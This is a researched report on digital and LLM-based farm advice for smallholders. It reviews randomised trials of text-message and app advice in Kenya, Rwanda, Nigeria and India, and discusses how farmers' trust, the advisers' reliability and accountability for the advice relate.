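# Trust and accountability in AI farm advice: the evidence from digital advisory trials

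## What is digital farm advice, and why can farmers rarely check it?

Digital farm advice is guidance on crops and livestock that reaches farmers by phone, through text messages, recorded voice messages, apps or chatbots. It is mainly for smallholders, who usually farm a few hectares or less, mostly with family labour. Governments, charities and companies run these services because in-person advice, the older method, reaches so few people. Since about 2023, some services have used large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write answers to whatever farmers ask.

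### Extension and its reach

Organised advice to farmers is traditionally called extension. An agent from the agriculture ministry or an NGO travels to villages, demonstrates a practice and takes questions. *Realizing the potential of digital development*, a 2019 review by Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, puts the number of government agents in low- and middle-income countries at about 400,000, with more than 1,000 farmers per agent in many of those countries. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1,000 to 5,000 farmers per agent in Kenya, against a recommended 400. An agent who made four farm visits a day, 250 days a year, would see each farmer once a year if there were 1,000 of them, and once every five years if there were 5,000.

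Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, cite a national survey in India in which 5.7% of farmers said they had received information about modern farm technologies from public extension agents. Bakshi, in *Situation Assessment Survey of Agricultural Households 2019*, dates that survey round to 2004, so the figure is better evidence of why people started building phone services than of farmers' access to extension agents today.

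Hiring more agents would only partly fix this. Farmers would still be hard to reach, because rural roads are bad and many Indian farmers live beside their plots in the growing season. A visit in June also doesn't help with an unfamiliar pest in August. Cole and Fernando describe how agents favour the farmers who are easiest to reach, because they have monthly quotas to meet, and groups with ties to the government, because of local politics. Supervisors can't easily monitor whom the agents visit. Farmers without an agent ask their neighbours, listen to the radio, or rely on the advice of the shop that sells them seed and pesticide.

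### From text messages to language models

Text messages were an early form of digital farm advice and are still among the cheapest. Thousands of farmers receive the same short recommendation, such as to spread lime on acid soil. Researchers have tested such messages in several East African trials. Farmers have to be able to read the messages, and they usually can't reply with questions.

Recorded voice addresses both problems. Avaaj Otalo, the service that Cole and Fernando studied among cotton growers in Gujarat, sent a weekly voice message on weather and crop conditions and ran a toll-free hotline. Farmers could record a question, and an agronomist at a local NGO would record a reply. They could also listen to the answers other callers had received. Over two years, nearly 90% of households with access called in and 40% asked a question.

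Smartphone apps add pictures, video and location, so that a service can in principle match its advice to the soil or to a pest outbreak nearby. Uptake has been patchy. In many countries of sub-Saharan Africa fewer than 10% of farmers use any digital agricultural technology, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*

LLM advisers are the newest generation, and some are already large. FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, takes questions by voice, text or photograph (Devex, *AI for agriculture*). Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 FarmerChat had reached more than 1.6 million farmers and given over 8 million answers in 16 languages. The Indian government has its own voice-first adviser, Bharat-VISTAAR. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) describes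 more than 140 million farmers as "connected", a term that could include farmers who have never asked it a question.

The generations of digital farm advice differ in whether anyone reads or hears the advice before the farmer does, and this matters more here than the technology. At least one person reads a text message before it goes out to thousands of phones, and on Avaaj Otalo an agronomist was responsible for each expert answer. An LLM adviser generates its reply in seconds, and the farmer is ordinarily the first person to read or hear it.

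### Inside an LLM adviser

The clearest public description of how these systems work comes from the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project that the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Five teams, including FarmerChat's, built prototypes for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows one question through the design the prototypes shared. In its example, a bean grower in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rain, calls the service and asks in Swahili when to plant.

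Speech recognition software turns the farmer's recording into Swahili text, and a translation program turns the Swahili into English. Either step can introduce errors before the system draws on any farming knowledge. In one Hindi case, the software transcribed "mushroom" as a similar-sounding word, which the translation program rendered as "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy came out as "money". The farmer never sees the English version of her question. An answer about mosquitoes would reveal the mistake, but she might not notice if the software swapped one crop disease for another.

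Next the system sorts the question. This one concerns beans and depends on the weather, so the program requests a forecast from an outside provider. It then looks up passages in a chosen set of documents for the model to answer from, a step called retrieval. Most of the AIEP teams used between several dozen and more than a hundred sources, often manuals from research institutes and government agencies. FarmerChat's 2024 version also rephrased the question in light of the conversation so far, broke it into smaller questions, fetched passages for each and ranked them by relevance.

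The language model then composes a reply in English from the forecast and the passages. A translator puts the reply into Swahili, a speech program reads it out, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked. The system works through English because, when Singh and colleagues tested FarmerChat with 2024 models, answers translated back from English were better than answers composed directly in the farmer's language. Newer models can handle Swahili or Hindi without a separate translator, which removes a couple of steps where errors can occur.

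This design relies heavily on retrieval, which Collis and colleagues call "not a full safety mechanism". The search may fetch the wrong passage, or the model may add something that no passage contains. Retrieval does leave a record, so an operator's engineer looking into a bad answer can see which documents the model was given.

Digital Green has since tried a different arrangement, described in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026). Digital Green further trains a model on short facts drawn largely from answers that agronomists have corrected. That model supplies the content, and a second layer turns it into a friendly reply with safety warnings. Part of the aim is to avoid vague advice. A general-purpose model tends to say something like "apply fertilizer appropriately", where a farmer needs to hear 120 kg of urea per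 hectare, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. Specific advice is more useful, but it can turn out to be wrong, while no harvest could disprove the vague version. The drawback of the arrangement is that the model answers from memory, so there is no retrieved passage to check when an answer turns out badly.

### How to read a trial

Most of what researchers know about digital advice comes from randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the service. Cole and Fernando randomly assigned 1,200 households in 40 villages to three groups of 400. One group got the phone service Avaaj Otalo, another got Avaaj Otalo plus a yearly session in person, and the third, the control group, got neither. The trial needs a control group because harvests vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to advice. Good rains, for example, help everybody's cotton, whether or not they use the service. Because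 only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average in wealth, skill, soil and luck, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance was caused by the service.

Researchers usually measure uptake, meaning whether farmers do what the advice recommends. They can ask farmers directly (self-reports) or check records such as shop sales and redeemed discount coupons (administrative data). The records are more reliable, because farmers who have received messages about lime all season may feel they ought to say they bought some.

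Trials often report uptake as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the group that received the advice divided by the odds in the control group. Fabregas and colleagues report a combined odds ratio of 1.22 for six text-message programmes that recommended lime. Suppose 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway. Their odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives odds of 0.136, which convert back to a chance of about 12% (0.136 / 1.136). In that case, the messages led roughly two more farmers in a hundred to buy lime. A reader who took 1.22 to mean 22 more farmers in a hundred would overstate the effect about tenfold.

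The size of the increase also depends on the starting rate. Across those trials, between 3% and 32% of control farmers bought the recommended input. The same odds ratio raises 3% to about 3.6%, and 32% to about 36%.

### What a farmer can check

A farmer can try advice on only one farm, one season at a time, without the hundreds of farmers and the control group that a trial has. The verifiability of a piece of advice is how well she can tell, before or after acting on it, whether it was right. This varies greatly with the subject of the advice.

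A farmer can check some advice before acting on it. If the service quotes a price for maize in the nearest town, she can ring a trader. If it names a planting week, she can ask her neighbours when they are planting, though they may be wrong too.

A farmer can check some advice only by following it. If an adviser recommends a fast-acting weedkiller that also kills her crop, she may see brown leaves the next day and have little doubt about the cause. This is about as verifiable as farm advice gets, but she finds out too late to save the crop. Her neighbours and whoever runs the service can benefit from what she learned if she tells them.

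A fertiliser dose is much harder for a farmer to check. If it is somewhat wrong, the harvest may be only a little lower or higher than it might have been, and rain, pests and weeding affect the harvest too. Slow damage to health is even harder to link to bad or missing advice. A man who sprays without gloves for ten years because nobody told him otherwise may fall ill, but people fall ill for many reasons, and he can't tell whether gloves would have kept him well.

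*Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for how much maize yields vary in Uganda. On research plots with the same traditional inputs and management, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 29% of the mean yield. On ordinary farmers' plots, it was between 26% and 55% within a single year. For the fertiliser example, we can assume a standard deviation of 30%, which is fairly generous, and good advice that adds 10% to the harvest, which would be a fine result.

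A researcher who wants to detect that gain has to choose two error rates. The conventional choice is 5% significance, meaning that if the advice does nothing the test will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty, and 80% power, meaning that if the gain is real the test will find it four times in five. In the standard formula those choices enter as the constants 1.96 and 0.84:

plots needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 / 0.10)² ≈ 141

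That is 141 plots with the advice and 141 without. If yields vary by 55% of their mean, each group needs about 474 plots. If the variation stays at 30% but the gain is only 4%, roughly the average that Fabregas and colleagues found for digital advice, each group needs about 880.

Now take a farmer who does the sensible thing and tries the advice on one plot while leaving another as it was. With 30% noise and a true gain of 10%, the advised plot will do *worse* about four times in ten. (This treats the two plots as independent. Plots side by side share their weather and give a somewhat fairer comparison, while comparing this year with last year is a good deal less fair.)

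Pooling results with the whole village doesn't solve the farmer's problem either. Bad luck on single plots averages out over many plots, but a drought hits all of them together. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, used seven years of farm records from semi-arid villages in India and three years from 1,352 households in northern Ghana to estimate how the return on planting-time spending changes with the rain. They then combined those estimates with long rainfall histories. In both countries, they found a 5% chance that the return measured in any one year falls within 30 percentage points of the expected return. This overstates how reliable a single year is, because they assumed perfect measurement and counted no shock except rainfall. Semi-arid farming is an extreme case, and one year's results should be more reliable for a farmer with dependable irrigation,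 but a great many smallholders depend on rain.

The value of the advice can also depend on the weather. In the Indian state of Odisha, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of a phone service were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of weather shock, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. A farmer there who had a calm year could accurately report that the service did nothing for her, even though it might still be well worth having.

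Even farmers who experiment every season can be slow to learn whether fertiliser is worth buying. Bold and colleagues bought 369 samples of urea fertiliser in Ugandan shops and found on average 31% less nitrogen than there should have been. They then simulated a farmer who draws the correct statistical conclusion from each harvest. She would quickly spot fertiliser missing more than half its nitrogen, but she would need more than ten rounds of experiment to get strong evidence that fertiliser of average shop quality didn't pay.

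Other researchers dispute the finding about the fertiliser. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024), in *Misattribution prevents learning*, point to multiple studies showing that nearly all fertiliser in the East African area they study is good, while farmers still believe that much of it is fake. They argue that farmers blame the fertiliser for bad seasons caused by poor rain or their own mistakes. Whichever side is right about the urea, years of use have not taught farmers whether what they buy is good. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it and have to take someone else's word for it.

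Farmers can still place a high value on someone else's assurance of quality. When researchers in Tanzania told farmers that a laboratory had tested the fertiliser and found it sound, the farmers were willing to pay about 50% more for it, according to the University of Illinois' *Tanzania farmers distrust fertilizer quality, are less willing to pay for it*.

A laboratory can test a sample of fertiliser to check the whole batch, but testing one answer from an LLM doesn't show whether the rest are sound, because each farmer gets a different answer. Cole and Fernando had a milder version of this problem in their hotline study. Callers asked about different things, so it was hard to say in advance what effect the service should have. They found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits. They attributed this partly to noise, and thought their study of 1,200 households was probably too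 small to detect such effects.

### Trust, reliability and accountability

People often run these three together, and when a farmer can't check what she hears they can come a long way apart.

Trust is a farmer's willingness to act on advice without checking it first. Cole and Fernando measured it by asking people to score phone-based programmes as a source of farm advice on a ten-point scale. Reliability is how often an adviser is right for a given crop, place and point in the season, and it can't be inferred from trust. Fabregas and colleagues report that 70% of Indian farmers distrust what extension workers recommend, but that figure doesn't measure how often the extension workers are wrong. Ideally, a farmer's trust would be calibrated, meaning that it matches the adviser's reliability on each kind of question. If an adviser were excellent on planting dates and poor on pesticide doses,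 a farmer with calibrated trust would follow its planting dates and go elsewhere for doses. To calibrate her trust, she needs feedback on whether the advice was right, and the harvest gives her very little feedback on doses.

Accountability means that some person or organisation has to explain how the advice was produced, correct it if it is wrong, and put right any damage it caused. A service can be reliable without accountability, at least for a while. With an LLM adviser, at least two parties might be accountable. One is the deployer, which is the ministry, NGO or company that offers the service to farmers. The other is the developer of the underlying model, who may not have considered farmers when building it.

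In many markets, customers help hold sellers accountable by leaving those who let them down, as diners do with a bad restaurant. This works poorly for advice on fertiliser doses, because a farmer who gets bad advice doesn't know it was bad and may well return to the same adviser next season.

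## Do farmers act on advice sent by text message or app?

Texting advice to farmers gets slightly more of them to act on it. The best evidence comes from *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), which reports six trials with about 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. The texts raised the share of farmers who followed a recommendation by about 2 percentage points, or roughly one more farmer for every fifty texted.

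### Six programmes in Kenya and Rwanda

The Kenya Agriculture and Livestock Research Organization (KALRO), a public agency, ran one of the programmes. Two non-profits, Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) and Precision Development (PxD), ran two together. One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that trains farmers and supplies them with fertiliser and other inputs on credit, ran the other three. All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, which reduces soil acidity. Few of these farmers had ever used it. Four programmes also recommended particular fertilisers.

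PxD's *Kenya Agricultural Lime Messaging Trial 2017* gives the wording from one of the One Acre Fund trials. The short version addressed the farmer by name, said that her soil was acidic and that lime would increase her yields, and gave a number to call. One Acre Fund sent it six times in August and September 2016, just before farmers had to order inputs for the next season.

The researchers had records of what farmers bought, so they didn't have to rely on farmers' own reports. One Acre Fund sells lime, so its order records showed which farmers had ordered it. In the other three trials, farmers in both the treatment and control groups got discount coupons, and local shops recorded who redeemed them. Coupons are an imperfect measure because they show what farmers buy at a discount rather than at full price, and KALRO's coupons covered only the season after the texts.

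The table shows the results for lime, smallest trial first. The 95% interval is the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the data don't rule out that the texts had no effect.

| Programme | Farmers | Control farmers who followed the lime advice | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya, 2015 | 773 | 12% | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2016 | 1,897 | 25% | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
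| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2017 | 4,884 | 10% | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2017 | 5,890 | 30% | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2018 | 32,572 | 32% | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
| One Acre Fund, Rwanda, 2018 | 82,873 | 4% | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |
| All six | about 128,000 | | 1.19 (1.11–1.27) |

The combined odds ratio is 1.27 (1.15 to 1.40) for fertiliser and 1.22 for all recommended inputs and practices together. The texts raised uptake by 2 percentage points for lime and 1 point for fertiliser. Farmers didn't cut back on other inputs to pay for them, and the researchers found no sign that the texts worked better for men, the young, the educated or those with more land.

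One Acre Fund's clients account for more than 80% of the weight in the lime average. They already received training and credit from the organisation that was texting them, which is a very favourable setting for text-message advice. The two IPA and PxD trials didn't offer that package, and their estimates were still 1.15 and 1.31, which is reassuring. But well-known and trusted organisations ran all six programmes, so the trials can't show how well texts from a sender farmers didn't know would work.

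The two-point gain from texts is not much smaller than what some far more expensive methods achieve. Large in-person field days in western Kenya raised lime purchases by about 4 points and cost $9 per farmer attending. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that getting one extra farmer to try lime costs about $1.50 by text and at least $38 by field day. One Acre Fund also paid its field officers 50 cents for each farmer who bought lime. This raised purchases by 13 points, far more than texts did, at a nearly equal cost of about $1.88 per extra farmer.

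### What made the texts work better

Most of the changes the organisations tried made no detectable difference. In one trial, farmers who got details about soil acidity in their area learned more about lime but were no more likely to buy it. One Acre Fund tested messages that compared the farmer with others, tried to build her confidence, urged her to order immediately, or warned of a loss instead of promising a gain. None reliably did better than the plain message, and messages addressed to the whole family instead of "you" did slightly worse for lime.

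In the second IPA and PxD trial, field officers also phoned some farmers to answer questions about the texts. More of those farmers had heard of lime afterwards, but they bought no more of it than farmers who got only texts. When farmers had to request the call, 13% did. Fewer than 1% of the farmers One Acre Fund texted rang its free hotline. Farmers were much keener to call Avaaj Otalo, perhaps because cotton growers with a pest problem have more to ask than maize growers who have just been told to buy lime.

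Some of these comparisons were too small to be conclusive. In the 2017 One Acre Fund trial, 3,325 farmers received texts, and about half of them got texts that included soil details. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 3 points or more, which is as large as the whole effect of the texts, so soil details may help a little without the trial having detected it. The evidence on wording is firmer because those tests involved tens of thousands of farmers.

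Each extra text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% to 5% on average, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The gain came from getting at least two texts, and further copies had no detectable added effect.

The effect seems to fade once the texts stop. A season later, the odds ratios were down to 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertiliser. Neither is clearly different from 1 or from the first season's effect, so the fading is likely but not certain. Farmers who were texted again in the second season kept buying, with an odds ratio of 1.29 for lime.

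Teaching doesn't seem to explain much of this pattern, since a farmer who learned about lime one year should still know about it the next, and a repeated text tells her nothing new. The texts did raise the share of farmers who could name lime as a remedy for acid soil by 8 percentage points, but they affected purchases about equally whether or not a farmer had already heard of lime. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of lime when they were deciding what to buy. If so, a service has to keep sending them every season.

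### Sales records and farmers' own reports

Farmers in four of the programmes also reported in surveys whether they had used lime. The odds ratios from the surveys were on average 1.19 times those from the sales records, so the texts appeared more effective in the surveys than in the records.

In the One Acre Fund trial of 2017, text messages appeared to raise lime use by about 4 percentage points in the survey and 3 in the sales records. According to PxD, 15.2% of texted farmers said they had used lime, against 13.0% in the sales records. In the control group, the figures were 11% and 10%. The estimated effect would have been the same in both sources if both groups had exceeded the records by the same amount, but the texted farmers exceeded them by more. The gap in this trial is small enough to be due to chance, but it was larger in the two IPA and PxD trials.

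Some farmers in the second IPA and PxD trial said they had used lime but had not redeemed a coupon for it. They may have bought it from places the records didn't cover, or told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. Fabregas and colleagues found signs of both. About a third of the farmers in the trial also took part in One Acre Fund's programmes, which gave them another source of lime. They were 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to report following the advice, with no matching difference in redeemed coupons, which suggests that some bought lime without using a coupon. But other reports may have been inaccurate. Among farmers who said they had used lime without redeeming a coupon, and who named a shop, 17% named one that had no lime in stock at the time, compared with 9% of other farmers.

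The true effect on lime use is probably somewhere between the survey estimate and the estimate from records. Records can miss a great deal. In KALRO's control group, 81% of farmers said they had used fertiliser, while coupons showed 41% buying it, though the two figures cover different seasons. For fertiliser, the estimated effects were no larger in the surveys than in the records. Readers should therefore be ready to discount the result of a trial that has only survey data, though they can't know by how much.

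### Where the 46:1 figure comes from

Fabregas and colleagues estimate that texting farmers about lime and fertiliser could return up to $46 for every dollar spent. They combined farmers' extra purchases with yield gains from other studies. None of the six trials measured harvests, because measuring enough farms to detect such a small effect would have cost too much.

The texts led the average farmer to buy 1.18 kg more lime, counting the large majority who bought none. In four agronomic trials in the region, the median gain was 10.3 kg of maize for every 10 kg of lime, worth about $2.10 after costs. That makes about $0.25 per farmer texted. The same method gives $0.07 for fertiliser. Seven texts at the bulk price of a tenth of a cent each cost $0.007:

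benefit-cost ratio = ($0.25 + $0.07) / $0.007 ≈ 46

At the roughly one cent per text that the medium-sized trials paid, the benefit-cost ratio is between 4 and 5. The estimate of extra lime is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.10 kg to 2.27 kg, so the lime benefit could be anywhere from 2 to 48 cents per farmer. The calculation leaves out the fixed costs of designing and running a programme, which matter less as more farmers join. It also assumes that lime bought because of a text works as well as lime did in the agronomic trials.

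Texts are so cheap that a large programme would probably pay for itself even if several of these figures were wrong. But the ratio doesn't show how small the benefit is, at about 32 cents per farmer per season.

Several of the researchers had ties to the organisations involved. Kremer is on PxD's board, PxD paid for part of the research, and two other authors worked or volunteered for One Acre Fund. These ties are another reason the sales records are valuable.

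### Trials that measured harvests

Sugarcane yields are easy to measure because the factory has to weigh the crop anyway. The Mumias Sugar Company in western Kenya buys cane from tens of thousands of smallholders and pays them by the tonne. In a trial covering 2,327 plots, Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues (2013), in *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production*, tested texts from the company that told farmers when a job was due, such as weeding twelve weeks after planting. Yields were 8% higher on the plots of farmers who were offered the texts. About a third of those farmers never signed up, and adjusting for this gives the 11.5% gain reported in the abstract.

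That result was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 15% around the 8% estimate. The gain was concentrated among farmers who had no recent training or contact with company staff. They may have learned from the texts, or worked harder because they thought the company was watching.

A year later the researchers repeated the trial on 8,081 other plots, including 3,768 whose farmers had registered a phone number. In *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance*, Casaburi and Kremer report no significant effect on yields in the repeat trial and describe the earlier effect as "large, though not always precise". Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan (2019) give both results in the abstract of a later version of the first paper. The first trial has still been influential. Members of the team founded the organisation now called PxD, building on this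 work and on results from a phone service in India, according to *Contract Farming, Technology Adoption and Agricultural Productivity*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

J-PAL lists several possible reasons why the second trial did not reproduce the first trial's gain. The season, the farmers and the plots were different, the company had run into financial trouble, and the second trial may have been unable to detect an effect. Although it had more eligible plots than the first, it could still have missed the effect if the true effect is smaller than the first trial suggested. Cane yields vary so much that an estimated gain in the first trial had to be about 7% or more to be statistically significant. If the texts really add 3%, most trials of that size will find no significant gain, and the few that do will overestimate it, with estimates at least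 twice the true gain.

The second trial also tested a hotline that farmers could use to tell the company their fertiliser hadn't arrived. About 13% of those eligible complained, and late deliveries fell by 23%. Neighbours who weren't in the scheme benefited too, because the company's trucks usually serve a whole field on the same day. The hotline produced no detectable yield gain either.

Among the apps, RiceAdvice has some of the best harvest data. A farmer supplies her location, rice variety, usual yield and the fertilisers she can buy, and the app works out a fertiliser plan. Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021) tested it in Nigeria and report in *One Size Fits All?* that households given only the advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%, without using more fertiliser overall. AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice*, a policy brief urging African governments to adopt the app, gives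 ranges of 7–20% for yields and 10–23% for profits. The advice-only results are at the bottom of both ranges and are the right figures for judging the advice.

The RiceAdvice results may be compatible with the East African finding that local detail adds nothing, because the trials tested different advice and measured different outcomes. The Kenyan texts gave soil acidity for an area, and the researchers counted how many farmers bought lime, whereas RiceAdvice tailors a plan to one farm, and the researchers measured rice yields. Better detail might help a farmer use fertiliser well without making her more likely to buy it.

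There are reasons for caution about the 7% gain. According to AfricaRice, the trial had 700 households in three groups, or about 230 per group. If the standard deviation of rice yields is 30% of the mean, reliably detecting a 7% gain in a single season would take about 290 households per group. Data from two seasons help, but the estimate could still be too high for the same reason as in the sugarcane trial. Three of the four authors work for AfricaRice. *Is personalized better* (Owusu, Arouna and Narrod, 2023) found that the app's benefits were stronger in the early years and then waned.

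*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports a more recent app trial on soil and land management, covering 1,760 households in 160 villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The trial tested three ways of delivering the app: through an agent, by self-service, and with both combined. Surveys in 2023 and 2025 recorded which practices farmers knew about and used. Farmers who had used the app, directly or indirectly, improved more than those in control villages. Most of the gain was in less familiar practices, such as water-harvesting bunds (low earth banks that hold rainwater), tree belts and intercropping. Practices that were already well known, such as organic manure, hardly changed.

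These results concern awareness and adoption, not yields or profits, and they rely on farmers' own reports, though an interviewer can at least ask to see physical changes such as a bund. A bigger worry is that farmers who take up an app may already be keener than their neighbours to try new practices, so comparing app users with control villages could overstate the app's effect.

### Mixed results, or small trials?

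Reviewers have often called the evidence on phone advice mixed, because some trials find an effect and others don't. One of the null results comes from Maharashtra, India, where Fafchamps and Minten (2012) studied a commercial service called Reuters Market Light in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*. The service sent subscribers 75 to 100 texts a month on prices, weather and crops, and farmers in some of the 100 villages studied were offered it free for a year. J-PAL's summary, *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*, reports that only 59% of those offered the service activated it, partly because some expected a bill later. It had no effect on the prices farmers received, on crop losses or on how they farmed, though users were somewhat more likely to sell at a distant market.

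The other reading is that the effects are real but small, and most trials can't see them. Suppose that 10% of control farmers buy an input and texts raise this to 12%. With the conventional error rates, a trial needs

farmers in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,830

Fafchamps and Minten's trial of Reuters Market Light included 933 farmers, very probably too few to detect a change in farming practices the size of the one the East African texts produced.

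The East African trials suggest that sample size helps explain why some trials found significant effects and others didn't. The two smallest found no significant effect on lime purchases, while the four largest all found one. The first IPA and PxD trial and One Acre Fund's 2018 trial in Kenya both found an odds ratio of 1.15, but only the One Acre Fund result was significant, because that trial had 32,572 farmers and the other had 1,897. Simply counting significant results would make these two trials look mixed, even though their estimates are identical.

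The effect may still vary between programmes. Fabregas and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the odds ratios were equal, but with only six trials, the test had little power to detect differences. They did find differences when they measured the effects in percentage points. The six programmes were also fairly similar, since all of them recommended cheap inputs to maize growers in the same part of Africa.

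Sample size doesn't fully explain the null result in Maharashtra either. Farmers there sold almost entirely at a nearby wholesale market, so they could make little use of news about prices elsewhere. After the trial, the World Bank dropped a plan to extend phone-based price information to all extension agents in India. That may have been reasonable even if the trial missed a small benefit. Reuters Market Light cost about $1.50 a month, and a gain like the 32 cents a season estimated for the East African texts would not cover that.

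Small sample sizes explain the uptake results better than real differences in how farmers respond to the advice. It is still unclear whether the advice raises yields. The sugarcane result was not replicated, and the RiceAdvice trial would be worth repeating with several times as many households.

### Uptake and good advice

Even a perfect measure of uptake would show only whether farmers followed the advice, not whether the advice suited their farms. For example, the organisations that sent the lime texts based most of their recommendations on soil tests from the surrounding area, and the soil on an individual farm can differ.

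Fabregas and colleagues checked the lime recommendations against more than 9,000 soil tests. Where the programmes recommended lime, 68% of samples had a pH below 5.5, the usual threshold for soil too acidic for maize, and 90% were below 6.0. By the 5.5 threshold, about a third of the farms may not have needed lime. That probably overstates the problem, since soil tests are unreliable and One Acre Fund's plots responded to lime about equally above and below 5.5. Buying unneeded lime also cost farmers little, because buyers in the treatment group spent less than a dollar more on lime than buyers in the control group.

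The lime advice was probably right for most farmers, but the evidence for that comes from the soil tests and the experimental plots. In the sales records, a farmer who limed soil that didn't need it still counted as a success, so the odds ratio could have been the same even if the soil data had been wrong for a whole district.

Official advice can contain more expensive errors. Casaburi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson that farmers lost money when they followed the fertiliser doses recommended by a government-affiliated research centre. A text campaign promoting those doses might well have raised uptake by 2 percentage points, leaving the extra farmers it persuaded worse off.

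## Why did farmers come to trust phone advice, and was the trust earned?

Cotton growers in Gujarat came to trust the phone service Avaaj Otalo within two years. Calls were free, agronomists who knew local farming answered the questions, and the NGO behind the service already worked in the area. The trial that measured the farmers' trust found no clear sign that they harvested or earned more, so proof of benefit can't explain that trust, though the advice may still have been good.

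### The trial in Gujarat

All 1,200 households in Cole and Fernando's trial grew cotton and had a mobile phone. The researchers used scratch cards to assign them to the phone service alone, the service plus a yearly in-person session of about two and a half hours, or neither. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, the researchers added the session in case farmers wouldn't trust a purely digital service. That worry seems to have been misplaced, since households with the session used the service for only about an hour more over two years, and the two groups otherwise differed so little that the researchers combined them.

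Households with access called the hotline 22 times on average and spent about seven hours on the service over two years, including the weekly messages. But a tenth of these households accounted for 70% of the time spent on incoming calls. More than half of the questions were about pests.

Before the service began, the control group's trust averaged 0.6 on a ten-point scale. Access to Avaaj Otalo raised trust by 5.9 points, to more than 6.

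The rise in average trust probably exaggerates how far farmers changed their minds. The scale started at 1, so the control group's average of 0.6 is possible only if many answers were recorded as zero. Only 9% of that group used phone-based information. If the survey recorded a zero for everyone else, those users must have rated it about 6.5 on average (0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6). In that case, most of the rise came from farmers who now had a phone service to rate, rather than from farmers who used to distrust one.

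Cole and Fernando also measured what farmers would pay, which politeness is less likely to inflate. Most farmers bid the highest price they would pay for a nine-month subscription. The researchers then drew a price at random, and farmers who had bid at least that much bought the subscription at the drawn price, so they had nothing to gain by bidding low. The average bid was about $2, while the service cost about $7 per farmer to run for nine months. Farmers who had just had two years of free access bid only about 30 cents more than the control group.

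A low bid doesn't necessarily mean low trust, since a farmer may be short of cash or expect to hear the advice from a neighbour who subscribes. The cost would also fall with scale, to around $2 per farmer per year for a similar service with almost 600,000 users. Still, a change of 30 cents is much less impressive than a change of 5.9 points out of ten.

The trial can't show why farmers trusted the service. The researchers chose villages where the NGO's volunteers could support them, so some of the trust may have been there already. Farmers may also have liked getting advice from someone who wasn't selling anything. Cole and Fernando leave both possibilities to future research.

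### Pesticide advice and the farmers who followed it

Before the trial, 44% of control farmers named an input dealer (a shop that sells seed, fertiliser and pesticide) as their main source of advice on cotton pesticides. A year later, this share was 7 percentage points lower among farmers with access to Avaaj Otalo than in the control group, a difference significant only at the lenient 10% level. After two years, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, which could easily be chance, and farmers with access were 5 points more likely than the control group to rely on dealers for cotton fertiliser advice.

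The share of farmers who named phone advice as their main source of information on cotton pesticides rose by about 16 percentage points. The shares naming dealers or neighbours fell by far less in total, so most of the farmers who came to rely on phone advice probably had no main source before.

Farmers had little means of checking the advice they heard. The surveys included eight factual questions about pesticides, such as which pests a product controls. Farmers in the control group got fewer than one right on average at the start, and access to the service made no clear difference to scores. Cole and Fernando remark in an early draft of *The Value of Advice* (2013) that farmers appear willing to follow advice without understanding why it is correct. That is reasonable when the adviser is a good agronomist, and most people treat their doctors the same way. But a farmer who doesn't know what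 a pesticide is for is unlikely to notice when an adviser names the wrong one.

The published paper reproduces five of the agronomists' answers about cotton pests. All five name products and doses, but none mentions gloves or a mask. One gives the dose of acephate powder as 30 grams per pump and another as 20 millilitres. The second may be a transcription or translation error, since millilitres are an odd unit for a powder, but a farmer who heard it would have had to guess how much powder to use.

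### How the results changed between drafts

Early drafts of this trial's paper, which readers may come across, report considerably better results than the final version. The 2013 draft used a phone survey of about 800 of the households a few months after the service began. Cole and Fernando (2016), a draft with the same title as the final version, used the full surveys after one and two years. The final version used the same full surveys with different statistical methods.

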